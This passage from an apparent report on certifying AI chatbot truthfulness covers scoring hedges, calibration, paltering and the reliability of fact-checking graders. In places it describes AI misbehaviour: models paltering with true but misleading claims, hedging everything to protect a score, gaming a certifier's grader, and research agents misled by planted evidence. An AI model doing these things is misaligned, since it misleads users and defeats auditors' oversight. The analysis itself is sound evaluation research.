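Counting a hedged falsehood as half an error has much the same flaw, because hedging then halves the expected penalty whatever the odds. If a claim has a 99% chance of being true, stating it plainly adds an expected 0.01 errors and hedging it adds 0.005. At 60%, the figures are 0.4 and 0.2. A model trained to minimise its rate would therefore hedge everything, and this holds for a reduction of any size. Scoring gives the model a reason to speak plainly only if it also penalises hedging true claims.

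*Trust Before Fusion* (Eletter, Aijaz and Nakov, 2026) uses a scoring scale with such a penalty. An AI judge compares each answer with trusted evidence and gives 1 point if the answer is supported, 0.5 if it is partially supported, 0.25 if it is uncertain and 0 if it is unsupported. In a separate check of individual claims, an uncertain claim gets 0. "Uncertain" is the judge's verdict on the answer, so it needn't match the model's wording. If an auditor applied that label to all four hedged statements in D, the example model would lose 6 of 44 points (13.6%) on the first scale and 7 of 44 (15.9%) on the second. Both figures are higher than the 11.4% that comes from ignoring hedges, because the two true hedged statements also lose points. The model would therefore score better if it dropped its hedges, so the penalty for hedging a true claim can also be too high.

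### Scoring a stated probability

Forecasters have a standard solution to this problem. A scoring rule is proper if the best strategy is always to state the probability one actually believes. The best-known example is the Brier score, introduced by the meteorologist Glenn Brier in 1950:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

The outcome is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false, and lower scores are better. Suppose a model gives an 80% chance that the bridge opened in 1931. If it did, the score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04. If it didn't, the score is 0.8² = 0.64. A plain statement, treated as 100%, scores 0 if true and 1 if false. A stated probability of 50% scores 0.25 either way.

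The rule is proper because a forecaster who believes the chance is q but states p has an expected score of

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q)

Only the first term on the right depends on what the forecaster states, and it is smallest when p equals q. Exaggerating or understating confidence therefore worsens the expected score.

If every claim is plain, the average Brier score equals the falsehood rate, so the 40 plain claims in the example average 3/40, or 7.5%. To include the hedged statements, the auditor has to assign a probability to "probably". At 75%, each true hedged statement scores 0.0625 and each false one scores 0.5625. The four together add 1.25, so the average over all 44 claims is 4.25/44, or 9.7%.

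This rule rewards selective hedging. If "probably" counts as 75%, hedging improves a claim's average score when the claim has less than an 87.5% chance of being true, and worsens it when the chance is higher.

However, a certificate would be wrong to call the 9.7% a falsehood rate, because it is not a proportion. A model whose claims were all true would still score above zero if it hedged any of them. The Brier score also requires probabilities, which models seldom state in ordinary conversation. Kalai and colleagues point out that they can sound unnatural, giving the example of a model that is "1/365 certain" of somebody's birthday.

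### What "probably" means and which hedges count

Readers disagree about how likely "probably" is. US intelligence agencies officially use it for a chance of 55% to 80%, while the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change uses "likely" for any chance of 66% or more. Such scales exist because people had been reading the same words very differently. In the 1950s the CIA analyst Sherman Kent asked colleagues what odds they had meant when they jointly warned of a "serious possibility" that Yugoslavia would be attacked. Their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

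In the example audit, changing the value of "probably" from 55% to 80% raises the average Brier score from 9.1% to 9.9%. The change is small, but only response D contains hedges. A certifier using this method should publish a list of hedging words with a number for each, preferably based on a survey of the model's users, since the beliefs those users form are what matter. The certifier could reasonably list "almost certainly" as a plain statement.

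Some wording looks like a hedge but shouldn't count as one:

- A blanket disclaimer, such as "AI can make mistakes, so check important information". If it appears under every response, it appears under true and false claims alike and gives the reader no help in telling them apart. An auditor should ignore it. "I'm unsure of the dates in this paragraph" is different, because it picks out particular claims.
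- A hedge on another part of the sentence. "The bridge, which opened in 1931, is probably the longest in the county" hedges the length and states the date plainly. The extractor has to keep each hedge with its own claim.
- A less precise claim. Kalai and colleagues mention "sometime in autumn" as an alternative to guessing "September 30". This is a weaker claim, not a doubtful one, and the auditor can score it as it stands. If the birthday is in May, it is false.

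Statements that begin with "some sources say" are harder to score. They are literally true whenever two people have made the claim, so a model could use the phrase to pass on almost any rumour. It is safer to treat the phrase as a hedge on the claim than as a report of what someone said, because it names no source the auditor could check.

NewsGuard, a company that rates news sources and tracks false claims online, takes a strict line on hedged rumours. In NewsGuard's *AI False Claims Monitor*, its analysts test each chatbot on ten provably false claims that are spreading online. They ask about each claim in three ways: as a neutral user, as a user who assumes it is true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation. They put each of the 30 responses into one of three categories:

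- Debunk: the chatbot refutes the claim or identifies it as misinformation.
- Non-response: it neither recognises nor refutes the claim, and replies with something like "I do not have enough context to make a judgment".
- Misinformation: it repeats the claim, either authoritatively or with only a caveat urging caution.

A false claim therefore counts the same with or without a caveat, which is the "ignore the hedge" rule. This is sensible for NewsGuard's purposes because the claims are already known to be false, and a user who reads that a politician "reportedly" took a bribe, "although this is unconfirmed", will probably become more suspicious of the politician. The rule would be harsh for the opening date of an obscure bridge, where the evidence may be thin and "probably 1931" may be the most useful answer a model can give.

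An auditor can separate the two cases by the evidence available. Under Evans and colleagues' negligence standard, a hedge could excuse a false claim only where the evidence left room for doubt. If a quick search would have refuted the claim, the auditor would ignore the hedge and count the claim as false. The auditor therefore has to judge how strong the evidence was as well as whether it supported the claim.

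### Whether calibration needs its own certificate

Letting a hedge excuse a false claim makes sense only if hedged claims are about as unreliable as their wording suggests. This property is called calibration. Kalai and colleagues take their account of it from the statistician Philip Dawid, who used the example of a weather forecaster. A minimal test is whether the average forecast chance of rain matches the share of days on which it rained. Dawid's stricter test checks each forecast probability separately, so it should rain on about 30% of the days with a 30% forecast and about 70% of the days with a 70% forecast.

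Good calibration does not guarantee a low falsehood rate, or vice versa. If a model attaches "there is a 30% chance that" to a hundred claims and thirty are true, it is perfectly calibrated, although seventy of the claims have false content. A forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is also calibrated, but the forecasts don't help anyone decide which days to take an umbrella. Conversely, a model that is right 99% of the time could state its false claims with complete confidence. It would pass a 2% limit on falsehoods, but users would have no warning about which claims to check.

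Some evidence also suggests that training can change calibration. Kalai and colleagues reproduce OpenAI's 2023 charts of GPT-4's calibration on multiple-choice questions. The model was well calibrated after its initial training on text and less so after reinforcement learning, the later stage that rewards preferred responses. GPT-4 is now very old, and a multiple-choice test is very different from ordinary conversation, but the result is a good reason to retest each version of a model instead of assuming its calibration carries over.

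An auditor can test calibration without making the model state probabilities. Kalai and colleagues suggest checking for behavioural calibration, in which a model answers when its chance of being right is above a stated confidence target and abstains otherwise. The auditor asks the same questions with several targets and compares the results. Suppose a model answers 800 of 1,000 questions when the target is 50%, and 500 of those 800 when the target is 90%. It should have been between 50% and 90% likely to be right on each of the 300 questions it dropped, so between 150 and 270 of its earlier answers to them should be correct. If only 90 are correct, the model answered questions at the lower target that it should have left alone, and if 290 are correct, it abstained too often at the higher one.

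This test covers the decision to answer but not the wording of the answer, and it uses instructions that ordinary users don't give. A separate calibration certificate would therefore be most useful for products that output probabilities, such as a forecasting service or a tool that ranks possible diagnoses.

For a general chatbot, it is probably enough to exclude hedged claims from the main rate and separately publish the share of claims that are hedged and the share of hedged claims with false content. In the example audit, the main rate would be 7.5%. The model hedged 4 of 44 claims, or 9%, and half of those had false content, which is too many for "probably" even on the loosest official scale. If a model hedged everything to protect its main rate, this would be visible in the share of claims that are hedged.

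A certifier should also worry if almost none of the hedged claims are false, because the model is casting doubt on claims its users could have relied on. Anthropic's automated audit already penalizes something similar, marking a model down as evasive for "overly hedged answers" on socially or politically sensitive topics.

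## Scoring partial truths and statements that are true but misleading

The true but misleading statement in response A of the example audit still has no score. Auditors also find statements that are nearly right, and the two kinds are easy to confuse because people call both half-truths. The table separates four invented cases.

| Case | What the model states | What is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Near miss | The *Titanic* sank in April 1913. | It sank in April 1912. |
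| Missing exception | Patients pay a charge for NHS prescriptions. | This holds in England, but prescriptions are free in Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland. |
| Misleading arrangement | A new manager took over in March. Sales fell by a fifth. | Sales fell in January, before the manager arrived. |
| Answer to a different question | A wheelchair user asks if a hotel has step-free access. The model replies that a lift goes to every floor. | There are six steps up to the front door. |

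The near miss is false, and the auditor only has to decide how false it is. The statements about the manager and the lift are true, so a claim-by-claim check would pass them. The prescription statement could be true or false, depending on whom it covers.

### Near misses

Suppose the minor error in response B is a date that is off by one year. The auditor could count it as a full error, count it as half an error, allow it as within a set tolerance, or split the claim into the event (true) and its year (false).

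| Rule | Pooled claim rate | Any-falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|
| Count it in full | 3/40 = 7.5% | 50% |
| Tolerance band | 2/40 = 5.0% | 25% |
| Half an error | 2.5/40 = 6.3% | Needs a further rule |
| Split the claim | 3/41 = 7.3% | 50% |

A tolerance band is easy to automate, but no single band works for every quantity. A 5% band is reasonable for the population of a city. For the year the *Titanic* sank, it would accept any answer from 1817 to 2007. The width of the band also depends on the units. At 20°C, a 5% band allows an error of 1°C, while at the same temperature in Fahrenheit it allows the equivalent of 1.9°C. A certifier could set a separate band for each kind of quantity, but some small errors would still matter. If 51% of voters supported a proposal and the model puts the figure at 49%, the error is only 4%, but it changes which side won.

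Half credit avoids the sharp cutoff of a band, but somebody still has to decide which errors are near enough to qualify. It also makes the rate harder to interpret, because 5% could mean five outright falsehoods in every hundred claims or ten near misses. *Two-Level Meta-Rubrics for Evaluating Open-Ended Generation* (Chen, Feizollahi and colleagues, 2026) uses half credit in a benchmark that checks responses against a list of facts a complete answer should contain. A response gets 1 for a fact it states, 0.5 for a fact it partially states, 0 for one it leaves out and −2 for one it contradicts. The paper's example of a partial match is giving the correct genus but not the species. Half credit makes sense in a test of completeness. In a falsehood count, though, it would score both "it's an oak" and "it's a red oak" as half a falsehood when the tree is a white oak, even though the first claim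 is true and the second is false.

Splitting works when the wrong detail is attached to something worth knowing, as with the sinking and its date, but not when the number is the whole claim. From "the bridge is 310 metres long", an extractor could split off only the claim that the bridge has a length, which is true of every bridge and adds to the denominator without adding information. Splitting near misses but not other claims would also break the rule that the extractor must treat all claims alike.

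It seems better to judge each number at its stated precision. A number is true if the correct value rounds to it, so "about 300 metres" and "310 metres" are both true of a 312-metre bridge, but "315 metres" is false. Jackson and colleagues grade "25" as only partially correct when the reference answer is 24.8, but it would count as true under this rule. Round numbers need a convention, because "the castle dates from 1200" could mean that year or roughly that time. A number that is false at its stated precision counts as a full error, and severity weights in the certificate can reflect how much the error matters.

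### Exceptions left out

A general statement can be true even if it leaves out an exception. "Ducks lay eggs" is true although male ducks don't. Linguists call such sentences generics, and speakers accept them despite exceptions. But with a word like "always", a single exception makes the statement false. When Which?, a British consumer organisation, asked Microsoft's Copilot about cancelled and delayed flights, Copilot answered that passengers are always entitled to a full refund. This is literally false, so the auditor can score it without a special rule.

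Most missing exceptions are less obvious. For *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* (2026), the British fact-checking charity Full Fact put the same questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks and scored the answers to 22 of them by hand for factuality, transparency, timeliness, consistency and civic responsibility. Many answers were accurate, and no chatbot repeated the core misinformation behind the more sensitive questions. But where rules differ between the UK's four nations, several models presented one nation's rules as if they applied across the UK. A test that only looks for well-known false claims would have missed this.

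The auditor can settle many of these cases by restoring the context, as the extractor already has to do. If a user asks how prescriptions work "in the UK" and the model replies that patients pay a charge, the claim is about the whole UK and counts as false, because it is false for three of the four nations. If the user mentioned living in Leeds, the claim is about England, where it is true.

When the context leaves a statement's scope open, marking it false for omitting any exception would be too strict, because a model could pass only by listing every exception, however rare. A more sensible test is whether the missing exception applies to this user, or to a large share of the people who would ask the same question. To decide that, a judge has to read the whole exchange, not just the claim.

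### How a true statement misleads

The philosopher Paul Grice explained in the 1960s and 1970s how people communicate more than their words mean. Listeners assume that a speaker is cooperating by giving enough information, saying what they believe, staying on the subject and being clear. They work out what else must be true for the remark to make sense. For example, a wheelchair user who asks about steps and is told about a lift concludes that there are no steps, because it would be odd to mention a lift the user couldn't reach. Grice called this kind of conclusion an implicature.

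Grice's usual test is to add a denial of the conclusion and see if the result is a contradiction. "There is a lift to every floor, but there are six steps at the entrance" is consistent, so the original reply only implied step-free access. "The hotel is step-free, but there are six steps at the entrance" is a contradiction, because the speaker stated that the hotel is step-free. An auditor can use the same test to separate false claims from true claims that mislead.

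Counting only literal falsehoods doesn't always give a clear result. "They had a baby and got married" suggests that the baby came first. Grice treated the order as an implicature, but some later linguists hold that it is part of what the sentence states. A certifier therefore still needs a convention about where literal meaning ends.

In *Lying, Misleading, and What Is Said* (2012), Jennifer Saul argues that misleading is not in general morally better than lying. Roughly, a liar states something they believe to be false, while someone who merely misleads can produce the same false belief with a true statement. In one of Saul's cases, a would-be murderer cooks with peanut oil for a guest who has a deadly peanut allergy. When the guest asks if the food contains peanuts, the cook truthfully replies that there are no peanuts in it. Saul finds it absurd to think better of the cook for having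 avoided a lie. Defenders of the traditional view that lying is worse reply that listeners are partly responsible for the inferences they draw, but are entitled to trust a plain statement.

That dispute is about how to judge speakers. A falsehood rate measures output regardless of intent, and the two answers are equally dangerous to the person at the table.

### Experiments on paltering

In *Artful Paltering*, Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017) tested how well true statements mislead. They define paltering as the active use of truthful statements to create a false impression, and distinguish it from lying by commission, which uses false statements, and lying by omission, which means failing to correct a mistake the other person already holds. The reply about the lift has the form of a palter. A model that answers "*Falstaff*" when someone asks for the best of Verdi's thirty operas,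 without correcting the number, is closer to lying by omission.

Harvard later found that one of the five authors, Francesca Gino, had committed research misconduct in other papers, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Living #49* records who collected the data for this paper. Three of the other four authors report that Gino helped collect data only for a survey of executives, and the fourth doesn't know. The results below come from the paper's other studies.

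In the main face-to-face experiment, 80 students each played the owner of a piece of land and negotiated with a buyer who was secretly working for the researchers. The land was worth far more for commercial use than for housing, and the students earned more real money for a higher sale price. They knew that the buyer's firm built homes, and the researchers prompted them to ask if the buyer planned commercial development. Every buyer planned commercial development, but some admitted it, some falsely claimed to be planning homes, and some paltered with lines such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

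| Buyer's answer | Sellers who expected commercial use | Lowest price sellers would accept | Buyer's honesty, rated after the truth came out (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 92% | $53.6 million | 6.0 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.5 million | 3.0 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.2 million | 2.3 |

The palter worked about as well as the lie. None of the differences was statistically significant, although a study this small could miss a modest one. The experiment also had no group in which the buyer declined to answer. Since the sellers already knew that the firm built homes, some of them might have guessed wrong without any palter.

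A later experiment paired 98 buyers and sellers in an online chat. The researchers told some buyers to palter and others to answer honestly. In the paltering group, 83% of sellers wrongly expected residential use, compared with 38% in the honest group. The 38% is high partly because many buyers ignored their instructions, and 20% of those told to be honest paltered anyway. Buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while their sellers rated it at 2.8 after learning the truth. An auditor who checks the claims one at a time would judge the buyers' honesty much as the buyers did, because each statement is accurate.

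When 550 people imagined selling a faulty car, 71% of those offered a palter (a true but misleading statement) chose it over the truth. Only 55% of those offered a lie chose the lie, even though it had a better chance of making the sale. People seem to prefer paltering because it feels more honest. Training that penalises only false statements would also push a language model towards paltering, even if the model has no self-image to protect. In another study, with 255 people, participants rated their own palter as less ethical if the buyer had asked directly about the fault (2.7 out of 7, against 3.4 otherwise). This matters for a certificate because most of what a chatbot writes is a reply to a direct question.

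### True claims in a false order

*Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* (Zheng, Lapata and Pan, 2025) introduces MontageLie, a benchmark that tests whether automatic checkers detect a false story made from true claims. In its example, Mike is violent towards Amy, who leaves him and later goes out with John. A summary that puts the outing with John first makes it look as if Amy provoked the violence, although every event in it happened.

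They started with 1,303 summaries of television episodes and books. A language model broke each summary into events, a program shuffled the events, and the model wrote a new story in the shuffled order. At the easiest level, 80% to 90% of pairs of events were in the wrong order, compared with 5% to 15% at the hardest. People who read a sample confirmed that nearly all the stories kept the original events but changed the meaning.

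A checker then scored the true and false summaries against the source. The results below are the chance that it scores a true summary higher than a false one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

| Checker | Average | Hardest level |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore, which checks each small fact separately | 50.5% | 49.7% |
| GPT-4o mini, which reads the whole text | 64.2% | 58.6% |
| DoveScore, which checks facts and their order | 65.3% | 57.9% |

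Zheng and colleagues' method, DoveScore, separates events from descriptions, checks both, and multiplies the events' score by the share of event pairs in the right order. Suppose a story contains eight events and two descriptions, all true, but a quarter of the event pairs are reversed. It would score 100% on FActScore and 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 = 80% on DoveScore.

All three checkers in the table used GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, and a current model would probably do much better on the whole text. A better model would help FActScore much less, because splitting the text into separate facts discards their order before the checking begins. The benchmark is also somewhat artificial, because a language model wrote every false story and was instructed to present each event as happening after the ones before it. Some of the stories may therefore state the wrong order outright, and an extractor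 that kept "then" and "afterwards" as claims could catch those. Chen and colleagues similarly give the sequence of steps in a process its own pass-or-fail check.

An extra claim about order wouldn't catch the sentence about the new manager, because that sentence states no order. It also wouldn't help with the hotel, where nothing is out of sequence.

### Perjury and advertising

American courts and regulators have treated misleading truths in two opposite ways, and perjury law shows one of them. In a bankruptcy hearing, a lawyer asked Samuel Bronston if he had ever had an account in a Swiss bank. Bronston replied that the company had had one in Zurich for about six months. This was true, but he had also had a personal Swiss account for over five years. In *Bronston v. United States* (1973), the U.S. Supreme Court held unanimously that a literally true but unresponsive answer is not perjury,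 even if the witness meant to mislead. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Perjury Cases* explains that the lawyer is responsible for noticing an evasive answer and asking again. The jury considers only whether the witness believed the answer to be true.

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) judges an advertisement by the net impression it is likely to make on the public. A representation or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers acting reasonably and is material, meaning likely to affect what they do or decide (FTC, 2016). A literally true advertisement can therefore still be deceptive. FindLaw's *Frequently Asked Questions*, a guide for small businesses, gives the example of a mouthwash that "kills the germs that cause colds". The advertisement doesn't state that the mouthwash prevents colds, but a consumer could reasonably conclude that it does, so the company needs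 proof of this.

The FTC also looks at how an advertisement places phrases and images next to each other, and it treats an omission as deceptive if consumers needed the missing information to avoid being misled. It sometimes presumes that consumers will draw the false conclusion and sometimes requires outside evidence that they do.

The two rules differ for good reasons. Perjury can send a person to prison, and the questioner is a trained lawyer who can press for a better answer. A shopper can't question a poster. A chatbot user can ask a follow-up question, but the wheelchair user has no reason to ask about steps after a reply that seems to settle the matter. Failing certification is also a much milder penalty than a conviction. The advertising rule therefore seems the better model for a chatbot.

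### Counting falsehoods or counting false impressions

The case for counting only false statements, the standard Evans and colleagues start from, is fairly strong. Two judges with the same claim and the same evidence will usually reach the same verdict, and a developer can run the same check before release. The impression a statement gives, however, depends on the reader. "Crime rose by 5% last year" may be true, yet some readers will infer that crime is at a record high. Political arguments are often about which true facts somebody left out, so a certifier who rules on impressions will eventually have to rule on those arguments.

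Some evidence suggests that people can agree about misleading truths. Rogers and colleagues gave 100 people definitions of paltering and the two kinds of lie, then had them classify nine deceptive acts. They classified 7.9 correctly on average and were about as accurate on palters as on lies. In the online experiment, two assistants who classified the buyers' answers, including the palters, agreed almost perfectly. But these judges knew the truth and which belief was at stake. A judge in an audit first has to think of the false belief a statement might create, and two judges may think of different ones.

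One objection to the literal rule is that people act on their beliefs however they came to hold them. Another is that a developer could easily pass by replacing false statements with misleading true ones. For example, Evans and colleagues describe an AI that sells hats that block only UVB. When asked about ultraviolet light, it could say, "This hat blocks almost all UVB." Because that is true, the falsehood rate would fall to zero, but the AI would probably sell just as many hats.

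An auditor could also measure readers' beliefs directly instead of relying on a judge's guess. In *Do chatbots inform or misinform voters?*, the British government's AI Security Institute tested how using AI to find political information affected people's knowledge of the issues. This method is expensive, and it only detects false beliefs that the researchers thought to test for.

### A second judgement on the whole response

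The choice has a large effect on the example audit, although only one statement is in dispute.

| Treatment of the misleading statement in A | Pooled claim rate | Response-average rate | Any-falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave it out | 3/40 = 7.5% | 11.25% | 50% |
| Count it as true | 3/41 = 7.3% | 11.25% | 50% |
| Count it as false | 4/41 = 9.8% | 19.6% | 75% |

Counting the misleading statement as false raises the response-average rate by the largest proportion, because response A has only two other claims and so becomes one-third false. Counting it as true slightly lowers the pooled rate, so a model could improve its score by misleading people.

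Adding misleading truths to the falsehood count would give buyers the wrong idea, just as labelling unverifiable claims false does, and a developer could fairly object that one of the four "false" claims was accurate. A reasonable compromise is to keep the claim count literal and make a second, separate judgement about each response:

1. Several judges independently read the user's question and the whole response. Each writes down any belief about the subject that a reasonable reader would take from it but that no claim states.
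2. A fact-checker tests those beliefs against the same evidence as ordinary claims.
3. If a belief is false, the judges look for a correction in the response. One in the last line of a long answer may not be enough, since the FTC expects qualifying information to be prominent and unambiguous.
4. The auditor marks the response as misleading if most of the judges wrote down the same false belief. In a close case, the auditor can show the response to a sample of users and ask what they took from it.

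Writing the belief down turns a vague complaint into a claim that somebody can check. For the hotel, the claim would be "a wheelchair user can get in without using steps", which is false. The procedure also covers missing exceptions and false assumptions that the model left uncorrected, such as the assumption that Verdi wrote thirty operas.

For the example audit, the certificate would report that 7.5% of claims are false, that 50% of responses contain a false claim, and that a further 25% contain none but are misleading. The auditor leaves the misleading statement out of the claim rate because including it would lower the rate. Each figure can have its own limit, with a looser one for misleading responses if the judges often disagree. The certifier should publish how often the judges disagreed, because judges who rarely name the same belief would also produce a low rate of misleading responses.

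## Choosing the standard of truth

The auditor in the example ruled that 37 plain claims were true and three were false. Each ruling depended on a reference standard, which is the evidence the auditor accepts and the rule for judging it. A different standard can therefore give a different falsehood rate for the same transcripts.

Suppose the auditor searched the whole web before and now has to use one encyclopedia. The auditor reaches the same verdicts as before, except that the encyclopedia has no information on eight of the true claims in response D, which are about a small town's bridge.

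| Standard | Pooled claim rate | Response-average rate | Any-falsehood rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | 3/40 = 7.5% | 11.25% | 50% |
| Encyclopedia, leaving out claims it doesn't cover | 3/32 = 9.4% | 11.25% | 50% |
| Encyclopedia, labelling claims it doesn't cover false | 11/40 = 27.5% | 26.6% | 75% |

### Six candidate standards

| Standard | Truths it misses | Who controls it | How a developer could exploit it |
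|---|---|---|---|
| A fixed document or encyclopedia | Anything outside the text or newer than it | The publisher, or whoever picks the text | Train the model to repeat the text, including its errors |
| Open web search | Facts that are offline, paywalled or too far down the results | Search companies, and anyone who publishes a page | Publish pages that support the model's usual errors |
| Expert panel | Facts outside the panel's specialities | Whoever picks the panel | Lobby for friendly experts |
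| Scientific or official consensus | New findings, and anything on which no institution has taken a position | Academies, agencies and governments | Train the model to repeat official positions after the evidence has changed |
| Prewritten answers | Everything the questions don't cover, and right answers the writers didn't think of | The question writers | Train the model on leaked questions |
| AI grader with search | Whatever the search misses or the grader misreads | The grader's developer | Train the model against the grader until it learns what the grader accepts |

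A fixed document is the easiest standard to apply because it makes clear what counts as evidence. In Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024), a benchmark of 1,719 tasks, the model receives a document and an instruction to use only that document. Three AI judges from different developers then check whether the document supports the response, and their scores are averaged in case a judge favours models from its own family. This standard is sensible for a tool that summarises contracts but would be a bad one for a general chatbot, because it rejects true statements from outside the document and accepts errors copied from it.

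Even with prewritten answers, a judge still has to decide whether a response matches the answer. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* used two AI judges to grade responses to TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions. Switching judges changed up to a third of the verdicts.

### Wikipedia against the open web

The same study has the best evidence on how much the source matters. The researchers trained a small model with five published methods for making models more factual, then had each version write biographies. VeriScore compared every claim with ten web search results. The researchers then repeated the check with passages from the subject's Wikipedia article instead.

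When the checker used Wikipedia instead of web search, the average share of supported claims fell from 35% to 14% for the untrained model, and by about twenty points for every version that wrote at length. Wikipedia supported only two fifths of the claims that web search supported, while web search supported nearly all the claims that Wikipedia did. The search method may account for some of this gap, since the checker saw only short extracts of the Wikipedia article, selected by keyword.

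The ranking also changed. Two of the trained models scored slightly below the untrained one with web search but above it with Wikipedia, and one of the Wikipedia leads was statistically significant. The web-search gaps were only about a point, so that ranking was already fragile. Still, a developer free to choose the source could have determined whether the training appeared to work.

Subtracting these scores from 100% doesn't give a falsehood rate, because the remaining 65% or 86% includes an unknown number of true claims for which the checker found no support.

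### Missing evidence and misread evidence

A checker can go wrong by failing to find the evidence or by misreading it. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* separates these two kinds of error. The researchers had a small open model check 293 claims, first against a small set of passages chosen to contain the relevant evidence, then against full collections such as 20 million Wikipedia passages. With one search per claim, accuracy was 17 to 29 points lower on the full collections, so finding the evidence clearly matters.

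But many mistakes happened when the model had the evidence. With the small store, the system wrongly labelled 34 claims as lacking evidence, although the model had a complete set of evidence for 33 of them. In 15 of these 33 cases, the model did not decide. In the other 18 it decided, but a rule in the surrounding software overturned the verdict. For example, one claim was that Labor Day is incapable of honouring workers' contributions. The model found a sentence that contradicted the claim and correctly reasoned that the claim was refuted, but entered "supported" as its verdict. Because no passage backed this verdict, the software changed it to "not enough information".

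A current frontier model would presumably make fewer such mistakes. An auditor should still save the evidence behind each verdict, because the final score doesn't show whether a wrong verdict came from a missing source or a misread one.

Open web search is also vulnerable because anyone can add to the web. *Is Deep Research Reliable?* (2026) reports that misleading material leads AI research agents to false conclusions. According to its instructions for checking documents, fabricated ones often carry plausible web addresses that lead nowhere. A certifier can make planting evidence harder by accepting only pages published before a cutoff date and keeping copies of the pages it relied on.

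### How reliable experts are

Human checking is expensive. For *Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026), annotators verified claims from language models' answers from scratch, at about $7.50 per claim. Two more people then relabelled 50 of the claims, and all three sets of labels agreed on 94% of them. These two people received the passage that the first annotators had used, so the agreement suggests that people read the same evidence similarly, but it doesn't show that they would have found the same evidence.

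Experts do much worse when they have to find the evidence for difficult claims themselves. In *DeepFact*, Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues (2026) asked PhD-level specialists to check AI-written research reports in their own fields. A quarter of the claims were hidden tests with known answers, and the specialists knew that their full pay depended on passing such tests. They judged 60.8% of the test claims correctly. Four in five test claims contained a planted error, so the specialists must have misjudged at least about a quarter of those.

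The researchers then had AI agents check the same claims. When an agent disagreed with the current verdict, it had to submit its evidence for an expert to review. After four rounds with increasingly capable agents, accuracy on the hidden tests was 90.9%. Part of the gain must come from better agents and repeated checks of the same claims, but the result suggests that experts are more useful for settling disputes over evidence than for giving the first verdict.

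Experts sometimes disagree even about a well-defined task. For *Zephyrus-R1* (2026), three meteorologists labelled the same 100 claims from weather reports as supported, refuted or neutral, and disagreed substantially. An AI judge agreed with them about as well as they agreed with each other. In almost all the disagreements between AI judges and experts, one label was "neutral" and the other was "supported" or "refuted".

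### How reliable AI graders are

In the tests for GPT-5, OpenAI's AI grader agreed with people on 75% of claims, and staff who reviewed the disagreements mostly sided with the grader. This supports the grader less than it seems to, because a review of disagreements can't reveal false claims that the grader and the people both accepted. The 25% disagreement rate is also large compared with the 4.5% of gpt-5-thinking's claims in which the grader found errors, though the two figures aren't directly comparable because the claims that people checked may have contained more errors than usual. OpenAI was still using a grader with web access in August 2026.

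OpenAI published the grader's instructions for its tests on public prompts, and they are a good template for other certifiers. They allow up to three searches per claim and the verdicts "true", "false" and "unsure". If the evidence contradicts the extracted claim but not the original response, the grader must not count an error. However, the grader was o3, an earlier OpenAI model, and a grader may miss the same errors as other models from its company.

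The human audit in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* shows that a checker's rejections can be much less reliable than its acceptances. Two researchers labelled 300 claims without seeing VeriScore's verdicts. Where they agreed, VeriScore was right about 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected. The researchers judged claims only against the search results provided, so that evidence supported the other 35% of rejected claims. Any true claims whose evidence the search missed would add to these wrongful rejections. The researchers agreed with each other on only 78% of claims, which limits how precisely anyone can measure the checker's accuracy.

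False alarms matter most when a model is very truthful. Let r be the true falsehood rate, c the share of false claims that the grader catches, and a the share of true claims that it wrongly marks false. Then:

measured rate = r × c + (1 − r) × a

In *Auditing the Reliability of Multimodal Generative Search* (2026), an annotator identified 46 unsupported claims and 55 supported ones. Gemini-3 Flash caught all 46, GPT-5.2 missed one, and the false alarms numbered between three and five. These are impressive results, but three false alarms in 55 is still 5.5%. A grader that caught every false claim and had that false-alarm rate would give these results:

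| True falsehood rate | Measured rate |
|---|---|
| 0% | 5.5% |
| 1% | 6.4% |
| 2% | 7.3% |
| 10% | 14.9% |

Because the grader marks some true claims false, a model that never stated a falsehood would fail a 2% limit. A developer who halved the true rate from 2% to 1% would see the measured rate fall by only about an eighth. To correct this, people should recheck every claim that the grader marks false. At a measured rate of 7.3%, rechecking 73 of every thousand claims would cost about $550, at $7.50 each. Rechecking removes false alarms but not missed falsehoods, so people also need to check a sample of the claims that the grader accepts.

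Two automatic checkers can differ far more than this. *The Wisdom of the Loudest* (2026) examines 2,000 claims from Reddit's AI search tool. One checker found 28.8% of them unsupported by the evidence, and another found 11.0%. Both rejected the same 8.7%, and at least one rejected 31.1%. Both found finance to be the worst subject, so comparisons between subjects may hold when the checker changes, even if the overall rate, which a certificate with a fixed limit depends on, does not.

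These errors are a good reason to keep the grader out of the definition. If a certificate defines a false claim as one that a particular grader marks false, the grader is right by definition and nobody can measure its mistakes. A better definition of a false claim is one that a full review of the listed evidence would find false. The grader then estimates the result of that review, and the certifier can test how accurate its estimates are.

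### Truthfulness or credibility

Evans and colleagues use the phrase "truthful AI" for systems that rarely state falsehoods. Critics of the proposal argue that a certifier can require only credibility, meaning that the certifier accepts a system's statements. A standard may be intended to require truth, but a system passes by satisfying the certifier's process. Developers will therefore train systems to make statements the certifier accepts, even when those statements are false.

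The critics would therefore keep "truthful" for a system that makes only true statements, and call one that rarely states egregious untruths "credible". They expect the weaker word to lead to less misplaced trust. They would also distinguish a negligent falsehood, which is false, from a negligent suspected falsehood, which the certifier considers unacceptably likely to be false but which may be true.

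Their most worrying case is a false belief that nearly everyone holds and badly wants to keep. If a model denied the belief, the company behind it would face a public outcry, and so would a certifier who judged the denial true, so both have reason to let the error stand. Because people also expect a model to be consistent, a model that affirmed the belief would have to assert further falsehoods that support it, or contradict itself.

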